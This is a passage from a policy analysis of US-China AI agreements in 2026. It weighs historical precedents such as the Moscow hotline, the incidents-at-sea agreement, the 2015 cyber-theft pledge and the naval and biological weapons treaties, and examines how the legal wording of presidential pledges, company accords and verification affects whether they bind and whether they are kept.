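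Publicity has made the problem worse. The Americans used to mark papers for the reviews with Moscow for American and Soviet eyes only. A diplomat who attended two of the reviews recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that a pilot had broken the rules and would be punished. Today the United States and China often learn of an alleged violation from a video the other side has released, which would make it hard for most officers in either country to admit a mistake.

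### The 2015 pledge on commercial cyber-theft

The pledge that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made on 25 September 2015 resembles the AI agreements of 2026 more closely than any of the naval agreements do. It was a political commitment, made by two presidents at a state visit, about hard-to-observe conduct on computer networks. Each agreed that his government would not "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property through hacking to give its companies an advantage. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying, which both governments meant to continue. They also set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime and a hotline.

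Each president had a reason to agree. American companies had complained for years about Chinese theft, and a week before the visit Obama told business leaders that his administration was preparing measures to show Beijing it was more than "mildly upset". News reports said the measures included sanctions on Chinese firms. Xi wanted a successful visit, and he could avoid the sanctions with a promise that did not require him to admit past theft.

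Nine months later, China appeared to be keeping the promise. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) cited security executives and government advisers who thought so, and reported that breaches by China-based groups had fallen by 90 per cent in two years. The figure came from FireEye, an American security company that investigated break-ins for its customers. Its report, *Redline Drawn* (2016), followed 72 groups that the company believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests, from early 2013 to mid-2016. It identified 262 successful break-ins, 182 into American networks and 80 into networks in 25 other countries.

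FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives more than 70 break-ins active in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. A break-in that lasted six months was presumably counted six times, but the trend is clear enough. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. By the autumn of 2015 the monthly figure was below ten, according to the legal website Lawfare. Most of the decline had therefore happened by about the time the presidents met.

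FireEye suggested other causes for the decline. Xi was bringing China's military hackers under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for private gain, which may have stopped some freelance theft. Researchers and newspapers had exposed Chinese units by name in 2013. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with commercial spying, the first such charges against a foreign state's personnel. John Carlin, who oversaw that work at the department, pointed to the charges when explaining the decline, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*.

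The charges fit the timing better than the pledge does, but Xi's reforms began in the same period, so the dates cannot show which mattered more. Carlin also had a reason to credit his own department. The count covers only what FireEye could see on its customers' networks, so hackers who became more careful would look like hackers who had stopped. The company found that some groups had changed their tools after exposure, but saw no sign of a coordinated change in methods.

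The break-ins also continued. From September 2015 to June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan, including those of chip makers and an American healthcare organisation. In many of these cases FireEye did not see the hackers take anything. In one case they gathered files on navigation software. The pledge permitted spying for a weapons programme but not for a commercial competitor, and nobody could tell which this was without knowing who used the files. The word "knowingly" in the pledge also left room for dispute, because the groups included soldiers, contractors and patriotic volunteers, and outsiders often could not tell who had directed them.

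### What the pledge itself changed

American officials later concluded that the theft had resumed, or in some cases had never stopped. In 2018 the US Trade Representative reported continuing theft through hacking, and a senior National Security Agency official said publicly that China was well outside the 2015 agreement. That December the Justice Department charged two men whom it linked to China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security. It accused them of joining a hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems. According to the charges, the campaign had begun by 2014 and continued after the 2015 agreement. China denied the accusations.

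The Trump administration was using Chinese theft to justify tariffs by then, so it had a motive to find violations. But the criminal charges described particular intrusions in detail, and several allied governments supported the charges. China's civilian intelligence service very likely did not stop stealing commercial secrets for long, whether or not the military did.

The pledge may still have kept the numbers low for a year or two, since a surge in theft right after the promise would have invited the sanctions Xi had just avoided. It also made Beijing publicly accept Washington's long-standing distinction between spying for security and stealing for business. Two months later the G20, a group of large economies that includes both countries, endorsed the same principle. An exchange of favours between two presidents had thus helped produce a norm, as some supporters of the interest view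 would expect.

The norm gave American officials something to cite in 2018 but did not prevent the violations. The repeated game described earlier suggests one reason. Once Washington began imposing tariffs over a long list of complaints, only one of which was hacking, Beijing had less cooperation to lose by cheating. Private companies were regularly catching Chinese hackers, so weak detection was not the problem.

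The evidence for that interpretation is circumstantial. The Ministry of State Security may simply have taken over work from the military, with no high-level decision to abandon the pledge. Either way, if American chip controls keep tightening regardless of what China does on safety, an understanding on AI that depends on rewards will be harder to sustain than one that, like the hotline, each side would want anyway.

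### Talks that Beijing broke off

On 5 August 2022, three days after Nancy Pelosi arrived in Taiwan, China's Foreign Ministry announced eight countermeasures. It cancelled talks between military commanders, defence policy talks and the maritime safety consultations begun in 1998. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs and crime, although these had no connection with Taiwan or the armed forces. The two presidents agreed to restore the military talks only when they met at Woodside 15 months later.

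Beijing apparently chose these talks because Washington valued them. If one government wants a safety channel more than the other, the less eager one can use it as leverage. Chinese officers have also long argued that crisis arrangements encourage American forces to take more risks near China, so they may have thought they were giving up little. Winkler reports that over the past two decades China's leaders have repeatedly ordered the defence ministry to break off contacts, usually in response to US actions on Taiwan.

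The line between the US and Chinese defence ministries was of no use after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina on 4 February 2023. The Pentagon asked for a secure call between the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Beijing declined, and its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere. The danger was limited, since the balloon was already in the sea and the two countries' diplomats could still talk. But people propose incident channels for just this kind of strange, ambiguous event.

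The nuclear arms-control talks were even shorter-lived. Officials met in Washington in November 2023 for the first such talks in nearly five years, and China suspended them in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing had never been keen on the talks, because it has far fewer warheads than the United States and had little to gain from describing its plans. The arms sales may have been a convenient reason to leave.

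Biden and Xi nevertheless issued their pledge on human control of nuclear weapons that November, four months after the suspension. Sullivan (2026) writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the pledge took more than a year to negotiate, so negotiations on it must have continued while the broader talks were suspended. He adds that Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, which gave Beijing a diplomatic reason to refuse. The dispute over Taiwan therefore did not stop all discussion of nuclear risk, at least when the request was small.

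### Comparing the cases

| Agreement or channel | Legal form | Scope | Routine meetings | Break over Taiwan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Binding, between governments | One link | None required | No | Still in service |
| Incidents at sea, 1972 | Binding, between governments | Surface ships and aircraft | Yearly, with gaps | No | Fewer incidents at first, more dangerous passes after 2014 |
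| US-China maritime consultations, 1998 | Agreement between defence ministries | Safety at sea and in the air | Yearly, with breaks | Yes, in 2022 | No help in the 2001 collision |
| US-China encounters memorandum, 2014 | Voluntary rules between defence ministries | Ships and aircraft | Yearly assessment | Yes, through the 1998 consultations | Dangerous encounters continued |
| Cyber-theft pledge, 2015 | Political commitment | Commercial theft | Ministerial dialogue at first | No | US allegations of renewed theft by 2018 |
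| US-China defence phone line | Arrangement between defence ministries | One link | None required | No, in the 2023 case | China declined the call |
| Nuclear arms-control talks, 2023 | No agreement | Broad | One round | Yes, in 2024 | Suspended after eight months |

The two agreements that bound whole governments lasted longest. Winkler thinks their form helps explain this, because an accord signed by one Chinese ministry apparently does not carry the authority of the whole government. The argument over the 1980 review is better evidence that legal form matters. Cifrino's objection, which kept an angry navy in the talks, depended on there being an agreement that Moscow could accuse Washington of breaching. But governments that expect to keep an agreement are more willing to make it binding, so the form may partly reflect how much they wanted the agreement.

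A narrow scope seems useful but far from sufficient for an agreement to work. The hotline and the naval agreement avoided subjects that would have prevented a deal, such as submarines. The 2014 memorandum was just as narrow but had little effect, because it avoided the question that caused the encounters, which was who may operate near China's coast. The cyber-theft pledge was also narrow, but investigators could not always tell whether it covered a particular theft.

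Routine meetings worked well for the two Cold War navies. They let officers settle small complaints and gave each side a reason to behave in the months before a review. The hotline worked without such meetings, presumably because a communications link needs technical upkeep more than interpretation. The consultations with China were also routine, but Beijing could still cancel them in a day. Routine meetings probably help only when both sides already want to continue.

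Disputes over Taiwan caused the clearest breaks in US-China cooperation. No issue had quite the same effect between Washington and Moscow, which clashed over Berlin and several wars between their allies but did not usually respond by closing safety channels. The AI dialogue may have some protection, since economic officials run it and Beijing has lately kept up trade talks through serious quarrels. But in August 2022 Beijing suspended talks on civilian subjects, including climate, over a visit to Taiwan, and it could do the same to talks on AI.

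### How much so few cases can prove

Four features, each present or absent, can combine in sixteen ways, and these seven cases cover fewer than half. The features also tend to occur together. Both agreements that bound whole governments were with Moscow, where Taiwan was not an issue, so we cannot tell from these cases whether the agreements survived because they were legally binding or because Taiwan was not in dispute. The most informative missing case would be a binding safety agreement between the American and Chinese governments that had been through a Taiwan crisis.

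The seven cases are also not a fair sample. People remember the hotline because it succeeded, while rejected proposals leave few records. None of the seven limited what a country could build, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did for battleships and the Biological Weapons Convention does for germ weapons, so they provide little evidence about limits on AI development.

The evidence is thin and supports only a few modest conclusions. The long-lived hotline shows that hostile powers can sustain a safety arrangement. But neither the hotline nor the naval agreement shows that mutual interest alone is enough, because the hotline was also a legal obligation and the naval agreement relied on existing law. The 2015 pledge comes closest to testing interest without law or settled norms, and it seems to have restrained China only weakly, for perhaps two or three years. This single failure cannot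 establish a rule, particularly because Washington had started a trade war in the meantime.

AI also differs from the subjects of earlier agreements in ways that affect which lessons carry over. Sullivan points out that algorithms are harder to count than missiles, that the same model can have scientific and military uses, and that competing private companies lead American development. An admiral in 1972 could order his captains to keep their distance from Soviet ships and expect to hear quickly if one of them hit one, but a treasury secretary cannot count on an AI company to follow orders or report problems promptly.

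## How a promise between presidents could become binding

The hotline memorandum and the agreement on incidents at sea created legal obligations, but no promise about AI between American and Chinese presidents has done so yet. Making such a promise binding can take a surprisingly small change, because whether a promise is binding depends mostly on its wording. Ministers have bound their countries by signing a page of minutes, while a long, solemn document signed by 35 leaders created no legal obligations.

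### From a remark to a treaty

The table lists six forms that a promise between governments can take, from weakest to strongest. An executive agreement is an international agreement that a US president makes without the Senate's consent.

| Form | What it takes to make | What it takes to leave | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remark after a meeting | One official speaking in public | Silence, or a different account | Almost never |
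| Separate readouts | Usually some private agreement on wording | Omitting the line next time | No |
| Joint statement | One text that both sides accept | Going back on words both published | Usually not |
| Signed political commitment | A negotiated text and signatures | An announcement | No |
| Executive agreement | Wording that shows an intent to be bound, and authority under US law | Notice, on the agreement's own terms | Yes |
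| Ratified treaty | The same wording, plus approval by two-thirds of the senators voting | Notice, often six months or a year | Yes |

A remark can bind a state in rare cases. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to public statements, including some by its president, that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because the statements showed that France meant to be bound. Bessent, by contrast, was describing a conversation when he spoke about the Shenzhen summit, not making a promise to China.

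A joint statement is harder to abandon because neither side can deny the words. In a 1982 joint communiqué, Washington told Beijing that it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually. American officials assured Congress that this was a statement of policy with no legal force, and the sales continued. Beijing has cited the communiqué in its complaints about them ever since.

Signing an agreement does not necessarily make it legally binding. In 1975, 35 leaders signed the Helsinki Final Act at the end of a conference on European security, but its text says that it is not eligible for registration as a treaty. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was also a political commitment, so Trump was able to leave it in 2018 by announcing his withdrawal. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* notes that such agreements may still carry "significant moral and political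 incentives for compliance".

Although binding agreements are harder to make, they are not always much harder to leave. Either side can end the incidents at sea agreement on six months' written notice. When Jimmy Carter recognised Beijing, he ended a Senate-approved defence treaty with Taiwan on a year's notice, without asking the Senate. Members of Congress sued, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding whether he had the power to end the treaty. A Senate vote shows that a promise has wide support at the time, but it may not stop a later president from withdrawing.

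### How courts tell a binding text from a political one

In the 1970s Greece and Turkey disagreed about which of them owned the seabed of the Aegean. Their prime ministers met in Brussels on 31 May 1975 and gave the press a joint communiqué, which neither had signed or initialled. It recorded their decision that the International Court of Justice should resolve the dispute. Greece took the case to the Court alone the following year and argued that Turkey had consented through the communiqué. Turkey replied that a communiqué was not an agreement under international law.

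The International Court of Justice (1978) rejected Turkey's general point. It knew of no rule that prevented a joint communiqué from being a binding agreement, so the title and the missing signatures did not settle whether this one was binding. The Court looked instead at the text's "actual terms" and the circumstances in which the two governments had drawn it up.

Greece lost on those tests, by 12 votes to 2. The communiqué was worded as a decision, but it also brought forward a meeting of experts on the seabed, which fitted badly with an immediate promise to let either side go to court alone. In the months before Brussels, Turkey had offered only to submit the dispute jointly, after the two governments had negotiated a special agreement defining it. Greece had also called such an agreement necessary, and apparently never told Turkey before filing the case that the communiqué was enough.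 The Court decided only that it had no jurisdiction, and did not settle what else the communiqué might imply.

The document at issue in the International Court of Justice's *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994) looked even less like a treaty. The king of Saudi Arabia was mediating the two states' dispute over islands and sea boundaries. At a summit in Doha in December 1990, the three countries' foreign ministers signed minutes of their consultations. The minutes gave the king until the following May to find a solution, after which "the parties" could go to the Court. Qatar went in July 1991. Bahrain said that the minutes were only a record of negotiations.

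The Court disagreed, by 15 votes to 1. It held that the minutes created rights and obligations because they went beyond summarising what people discussed and where they differed, and listed commitments that the governments had accepted, some with immediate effect.

Bahrain's foreign minister said he had never thought he was making a binding agreement, and that under his country's constitution he could not have made one that took effect on signature. The Court saw no need to consider what he or his Qatari counterpart had intended. Because he had signed a text that recorded commitments, he could not later say he had meant only a "political understanding". Qatar's six-month delay in registering the minutes with the UN also made no difference, nor did the possibility that Qatar had ignored its own constitutional procedure for treaties.

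Lawyers often describe the test as one of intent, and the two rulings show that a court infers intent from the words and the setting, giving little weight to what an official says he was thinking. A negotiator can therefore bind his country without meaning to. The usual protection is a statement in the text that it creates no legal obligation.

China has itself argued that joint statements can bind the governments that make them. When the Philippines brought a case against it over the South China Sea, China refused to take part but maintained that the two countries had already bound themselves to settle the dispute by negotiation. It relied partly on joint statements and on a 2002 declaration with the countries of South-East Asia, in which the signatories "undertake" to resolve disputes peacefully. The tribunal held in 2015 that the declaration was political rather than legally binding, noting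 that Chinese officials had described it as political themselves. Legal advisers in Washington will remember that China may claim a political text is binding when that serves its interests.

No court is likely to rule on an AI agreement between the two countries. Neither accepts the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction, so they would have to agree separately to send a case there. Past rulings matter mainly because both governments' lawyers use them to decide what a draft would commit their country to.

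### The two human-control pledges

The 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons consists of one sentence in each of two documents. In the American one, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The English version of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) has "stressed" instead of "affirmed", but the rest of the sentence is identical. The wording is so similar that officials had clearly agreed on it. Sullivan also told reporters beforehand, according to a White House transcript, that the agreement would "be reflected in the readout".

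The documents differ in what surrounds the sentence. Only the White House added that the leaders had stressed the need to develop military AI in "a prudent and responsible manner". Beijing put the nuclear sentence at the very end of the main text, which the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, thought might reflect reluctance.

The nuclear pledge belongs among the separate readouts in the table, though the matching wording brings it close to a joint statement. It would still fail the Court's tests, because both versions record only that the presidents saw a need, not that either country will act. The circumstances also suggest a political statement. Biden was about to leave office and, according to the Lowy Institute, Sullivan called the pledge a starting point that needed much more work through military channels.

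The pledge of November 2026 is weaker because it has no agreed wording. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included it, and Bessent worded it in three ways in one interview, quoted by Reuters in The Straits Times. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved".

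These would be three different obligations. The broadest would apply to a computer that chooses which of two roads a supply convoy takes. The version about major actions seems to require human control throughout the action. An army could satisfy the narrowest by having a general approve the start of a campaign and letting machines run the rest.

The Chinese record doesn't help to choose between them. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) attributes to Xi the statement that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", and the passage doesn't mention armed forces. Elsewhere the article reports that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship, so it distinguishes what both presidents had accepted from what Xi had proposed, and it presents human control as Xi's proposal.

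The 2026 pledge is a remark made after a meeting, and one side's readout partly supports it. It may still be true. International law allows for spoken agreements, and although the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers only written ones, it does not affect the legal force of others. But anyone claiming that this pledge was binding would have to say what its terms were.

### What drafting would change

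The cheapest improvement would be for both governments to publish the same sentence as a joint statement. After that, progress depends on the verbs and the final clauses. A US government guide, NOAA's *Guidance on Legal Determinations Under the Case-Zablocki Act*, explains that a binding agreement needs significance, specificity and an intention to be bound, and that some terms are signs of that intention. "Shall", "Parties" and "enter into force" usually point to a legal obligation, while "should", "intend" and "participants" point away from one. The human-control pledges might develop like this:

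- As a joint statement: "The two presidents affirm that a human must decide to use nuclear weapons or to begin a major military operation."
- As a signed political commitment: "The United States and China intend to keep a human in command of these decisions. This document creates no legal obligation."
- As a binding agreement: "Each Party shall ensure that a person with legal authority approves these decisions before its forces act on them. This Agreement shall enter into force on signature."

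None of these drafts defines "major", and stronger verbs would not fix that. Making the promise binding without defining the term would turn each side's political grievance into a legal one.

"Autonomous" is an even more troublesome word. According to Breaking Defense, Beijing has tended to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can switch it off once it is running. A swarm of drones that chose its own targets would fall outside that definition if an officer could call it back. If both presidents signed a ban on autonomous AI in major operations, China could therefore keep almost every system that American officials thought it had given up. It would be safer to describe what the human has to do, as the third draft does.

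The drafters would also have to decide how much of the nuclear system to cover. The 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France applies to all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, so it covers the systems that warn of an attack as well as the launch order. Washington included this wording in the first version of its Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023 but removed it before the final one. Bonnie Jenkins, the American official in charge, explained that many governments had welcomed the line but that it might have become "a stumbling block" to others. Negotiators with China would also have to choose between a stronger text and one that is easier to agree on.

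The G20 summit in Miami gives Trump and Xi an early opportunity to put something in writing, plausibly a joint statement. A binding agreement is much less plausible because Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (quoted by VOA), although he might not consider a deal with one other country globalist.

### Approval in Washington

The Senate must consent before a treaty can bind the United States (Mulligan, 2018, *International Law and Agreements*). If all 100 senators voted, a treaty would need 67 votes, which means many from both parties.

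An executive agreement avoids that vote, but the president still needs authority to make it, such as an earlier treaty, an act of Congress or his own constitutional powers. According to *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, a guide from the American Society of International Law, the president can make some agreements alone as commander in chief and chief diplomat, but the scope of these powers is "somewhat vague". The hotline memorandum and the incidents at sea agreement were both executive agreements. An AI incident channel is similar enough that a president could probably bind the country to it in the same way.

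A binding human-control pledge would be harder. Breaking Defense wrote in 2023 that US law arguably prevents a president from accepting binding limits on military AI without Congress. The main obstacle is the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, which requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any obligation to limit American forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner". For this reason, Richard Nixon submitted an interim agreement on Soviet and American missiles to Congress in 1972, and both houses approved it by ordinary majorities. It is debatable whether keeping a human in charge of a launch decision limits armaments, since it doesn't remove any weapons. Requiring a person to approve actions during combat probably would count as a limit on forces, because it would slow them down.

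Congress has also tried to track non-binding promises. Since 1972, the Case-Zablocki Act has required the executive branch to tell Congress about international agreements other than treaties. For decades, officials read the Act as excluding non-binding agreements. A Senate committee complained in 2022 that as these multiplied, there was "increasingly less visibility" into what the government had promised, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*. Congress changed the law that December, and the State Department (2023) issued the regulations implementing the change.

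The State Department must now include "qualifying" non-binding instruments in its monthly report to Congress. The main test, quoted in the legal commentary *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements*, is whether an instrument could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on American foreign policy. An instrument also qualifies if the chair or the senior opposition member of the Senate or House foreign affairs committee asks for it in writing. According to the federal regulations in eCFR's *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), the rules apply to every agency that negotiates agreements, so they cover the Treasury under Bessent.

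The statutory duty to report does not cover non-binding instruments that rest on the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, so a military understanding on AI might never appear in the reports if the Pentagon handled it. A signed text on the incident channel would very likely count as an "instrument", but a remark on television probably would not. Even if the promise were reported, Congress could not veto it. The regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, also provide that failing to follow them does not change the status of a non-binding instrument.

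### Approval in Beijing

Under China's 1990 law on treaty procedure, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, decides whether to ratify the most important agreements. These include political treaties, border treaties, and any agreement that conflicts with existing Chinese law. The president then ratifies them in line with the committee's decision. The State Council, China's cabinet, approves many lesser agreements, and ministries can conclude others within their own field.

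The law also distinguishes between agreements made in the name of the People's Republic, its government, and a single department. The military arrangements with Washington that Beijing found easy to suspend were department-level agreements between defence ministries. American negotiators who wanted a more durable agreement on AI could ask for a text in the name of the government or the state, which Vice Premier He Lifeng could obtain more easily than a ministry could.

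The Standing Committee is very unlikely to reject an agreement that Xi supports, because the Communist Party's leaders settle such questions before it votes. Approval is therefore much quicker than in the Senate, but Washington learns less from it. When 67 senators vote for a treaty, people outside the administration have examined and accepted it. A vote in Beijing mostly confirms Xi's support, which he had already shown by signing.

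### Promises about private companies

A president's promise to test AI models or report escaped agents binds American companies such as OpenAI and Google only if a statute, regulation or contract requires them to do those things. Even a ratified treaty may not be enough, because the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some treaties have no effect in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out.

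The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for passing such a law. The United States ratified it in 1997, and the next year Congress required private chemical companies to report on certain substances and admit international inspectors. China also joined the convention and regulates its chemical industry under it. Both countries have therefore made private firms carry out a treaty, but those firms mostly sold ordinary chemicals and had little reason to want the banned ones, whereas AI companies would be accepting rules on their main product.

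A president can sometimes act by regulation under an existing law. Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies, that made developers report their largest training runs and safety tests, but the requirement ended when Trump cancelled the order. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents, but the reports go to a state office that has no part in diplomacy. Contracts are more limited, because the Pentagon can insist on safety terms only for the systems it buys.

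Trump has relied on voluntary promises instead. On 29 September 2026, four days after the two governments published their AI agreements, he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is not legally enforceable, but Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported.

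On 3 December, officials met the signatories to set deadlines. CNA lists the companies as SpaceX (which owns the developer xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December, each is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will put controls in place, including ones that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls.

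The wording of the companies' promises varies in strength, as it does in agreements between governments. In the White House's summary, the companies "committed to" the minimum standards but only "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, so a company whose committee first met in March would not have broken its promise.

The accord could still acquire some legal force indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might act against a firm that falsely and publicly claimed to have an auditor. But none of the milestones in CNA's report requires a company to tell the government about an incident, so the US government could promise to warn China and then fail to do so because it didn't know about the incident.

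Under international law, a state can't excuse breaking a treaty by citing gaps in its own laws. American lawyers would therefore want the duty to warn China to cover only incidents "of which the government is aware", so that a company's failure to report an incident would not put the United States in breach. China could fairly object that this wording gives the American government a reason not to find out about incidents. A better text would also require each government to make its own developers report them, and in the United States Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law to do that.

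Beijing can impose such a duty much more easily. It already reviews many AI services before the public can use them, and it can punish a company quickly. In 2021 regulators removed the ride-hailing company Didi from Chinese app stores days after it listed its shares in New York. Later that year the industry ministry suspended a security partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for not promptly reporting a serious flaw it had found in widely used software. The business had told the software's American-based developers about the flaw. Chinese AI companies will have learned from that case to tell the ministry first.

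A company that expects punishment for an accident has a strong reason to hide it, so the power to demand reports does not guarantee honest ones. The ministry also cannot control a model that people abroad have downloaded. Beijing's orders to companies are often private, so Washington might not know whether Beijing had issued a promised order or later withdrawn it. American statutes are public, so Beijing can read them, but they are slow to pass.

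### Whether legal form changes behaviour

In 2000, the political scientist Beth Simmons found evidence that legal commitments affect what governments do. She studied an International Monetary Fund rule under which members give up certain restrictions on foreign payments. Governments that had formally accepted the obligation were less likely to impose the restrictions than similar governments that had not, even in hard economic times. Simmons thought they were protecting their reputation for keeping commitments.

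Jana von Stein re-examined the question in 2005 and came to a different conclusion. Governments that accepted the obligation had often been preparing for years to live without restrictions, sometimes with the Fund's encouragement. Once she allowed for this, the legal commitment seemed to have little effect of its own, because most of the governments that accepted it were going to comply anyway.

Arms control offers examples both for and against relying on informal promises. In 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most of America's short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps about a week later. The two countries removed thousands of weapons without a signed agreement, though Washington later accused Russia of not finishing its part. New START was a ratified treaty, yet Russia stopped taking part in its inspections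 and data exchanges in 2023 while it was still in force. However, the legal argument that kept the US Navy in its 1980 review with the Soviet navy would not have worked for a promise made at a press conference.

Von Stein's objection is strong when a promise mostly requires what a government would do anyway, as the nuclear pledge does. Turning that pledge into a treaty would probably do very little to change who launches Chinese or American missiles. A promise to report incidents is different, because the government has to get the information from companies that may prefer to withhold it. A binding agreement would give an American president a reason to ask Congress for a reporting law, which would still apply to the companies even if the president later lost interest in the agreement.

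## The case against signing, and whether compliance could be checked

Some critics think the United States should sign no AI agreement with China, whatever its legal form. Shortly before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* welcomed the talks but warned against letting them produce formal commitments. The institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that outsiders cannot tell whether an AI research programme complies with a treaty, so cheating carries little risk and a country that keeps its word will fall behind one that cheats.

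Between the world wars, naval treaties limited warships by tonnage, roughly a ship's weight. R Street thinks AI has no such measure, because the number of parameters in a model (the values that training adjusts) is a poor guide to what the model can do.

The R Street Institute favours continuous dialogue, voluntary norms and crisis channels, and it cites the Moscow-Washington hotline as the kind of thing talks should produce. The hotline is an awkward example because the two governments created it by signing a binding agreement. R Street's real objection is to limits on what American companies may build, and it worries that finance officials such as Bessent will accept them to have something to announce at a summit.

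NIPP (2026), a paper from an American defence policy think tank, adds that China takes the benefits of trade agreements and uses its power to stop other countries from enforcing them. It predicts that AI rules would burden the United States more than China. The 2015 cyber-theft pledge gives this view some support. But distrust of China is a reason to demand inspections as well as to refuse to sign.

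### The Washington Naval Treaty

R Street bases its case on two treaties. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the tonnage of their battleships. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, they also agreed to build no new battleships for ten years.

According to the R Street Institute, the treaty appeared to work for about a decade, while the five navies designed their ships to fit its limits. Japan then withdrew in 1934 and began building without restriction. The others had organised their fleets around rules their rival no longer accepted, so the treaty had only changed the form of the competition, to the advantage of the country willing to leave.

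R Street blames this on the difficulty of verification and the low penalty for defecting, but verification had little to do with Japan's exit. Japan gave notice in December 1934, as the treaty allowed, and the limits bound it until the end of 1936, so everyone knew it was leaving. The other powers could also respond. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty in 1936 that let them exceed its limits if a country outside the treaty did, and in 1938 they raised the battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. In 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the US Navy by about 70 per cent, which Japan could not match.

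The treaty also ended an expensive battleship race and, while it held, kept Japan to 60 per cent of American battleship tonnage. Congress's unwillingness to pay for more ships limited the US Navy more than the treaty did, and for much of the period the fleet was smaller than the treaty allowed.

R Street is right that competition moved elsewhere. The treaty capped the size of each cruiser but not the number, and the navies built many of them until a second treaty limited the number in 1930. The United States had also promised not to strengthen its bases in the Philippines and Guam, and lost years of construction there were harder to make up than a shortage of ships. The restriction on bases is probably the best evidence that keeping the treaty hurt the Americans.

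Tonnage was a less reliable measure than R Street implies. The treaty had no inspectors, and governments declared the weight of their own ships. Japan and Italy built cruisers over the 10,000-ton limit and understated their weight. But nobody could hide a battleship, so the treaty could tolerate some cheating on cruisers. An AI limit would similarly need a measure that catches violations large enough to matter, even if it misses small ones.

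Japan's exit from the naval treaty is still a warning about how an AI agreement should end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) found that neither the naval treaty nor several later ones set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had served its purpose. They mainly covered withdrawal by a single country. For a limit on AI training, Finke recommends four months' notice, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. Japan's rivals had two years' notice, but battleships took longer than that to build.

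### The Biological Weapons Convention

The other treaty is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans germ and toxin weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street considers this worse than Japan's exit because the complying countries had no warning. It adds that South Africa and Iraq also developed such weapons, though Iraq did not ratify the convention until 1991.

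The Soviet programme is a real example of the secret cheating that R Street fears. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The American government said the next year that it suspected a violation, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until Boris Yeltsin did so in 1992. Even after a fatal accident, outsiders did not have enough evidence to prove what the laboratory was doing.

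But the convention had no inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Governments later spent years negotiating a protocol to add laboratory visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect its companies' secrets and its own defensive research. The convention is therefore good evidence that an unverified ban will not stop a determined government, but not that a verified ban would fail too.

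The honest side also probably lost little. Richard Nixon had given up biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, because they were unpredictable and the United States had nuclear weapons. The Soviet programme was dangerous, but it gave Moscow no obvious advantage in the Cold War. Cheating on AI may be more dangerous than this precedent suggests, because an advanced AI system would be useful every day, in business as well as war. A country that secretly broke a limit could gain far more than the Soviet Union did from its biological weapons.

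### The case for a verified limit

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) start from the same distrust as R Street but reach the opposite conclusion. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that believes AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. They write that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent.

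They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, developers elsewhere would catch up in perhaps two years. They therefore want the two to lead a coalition that would eventually include nearly every country, and to independently verify each other's compliance.

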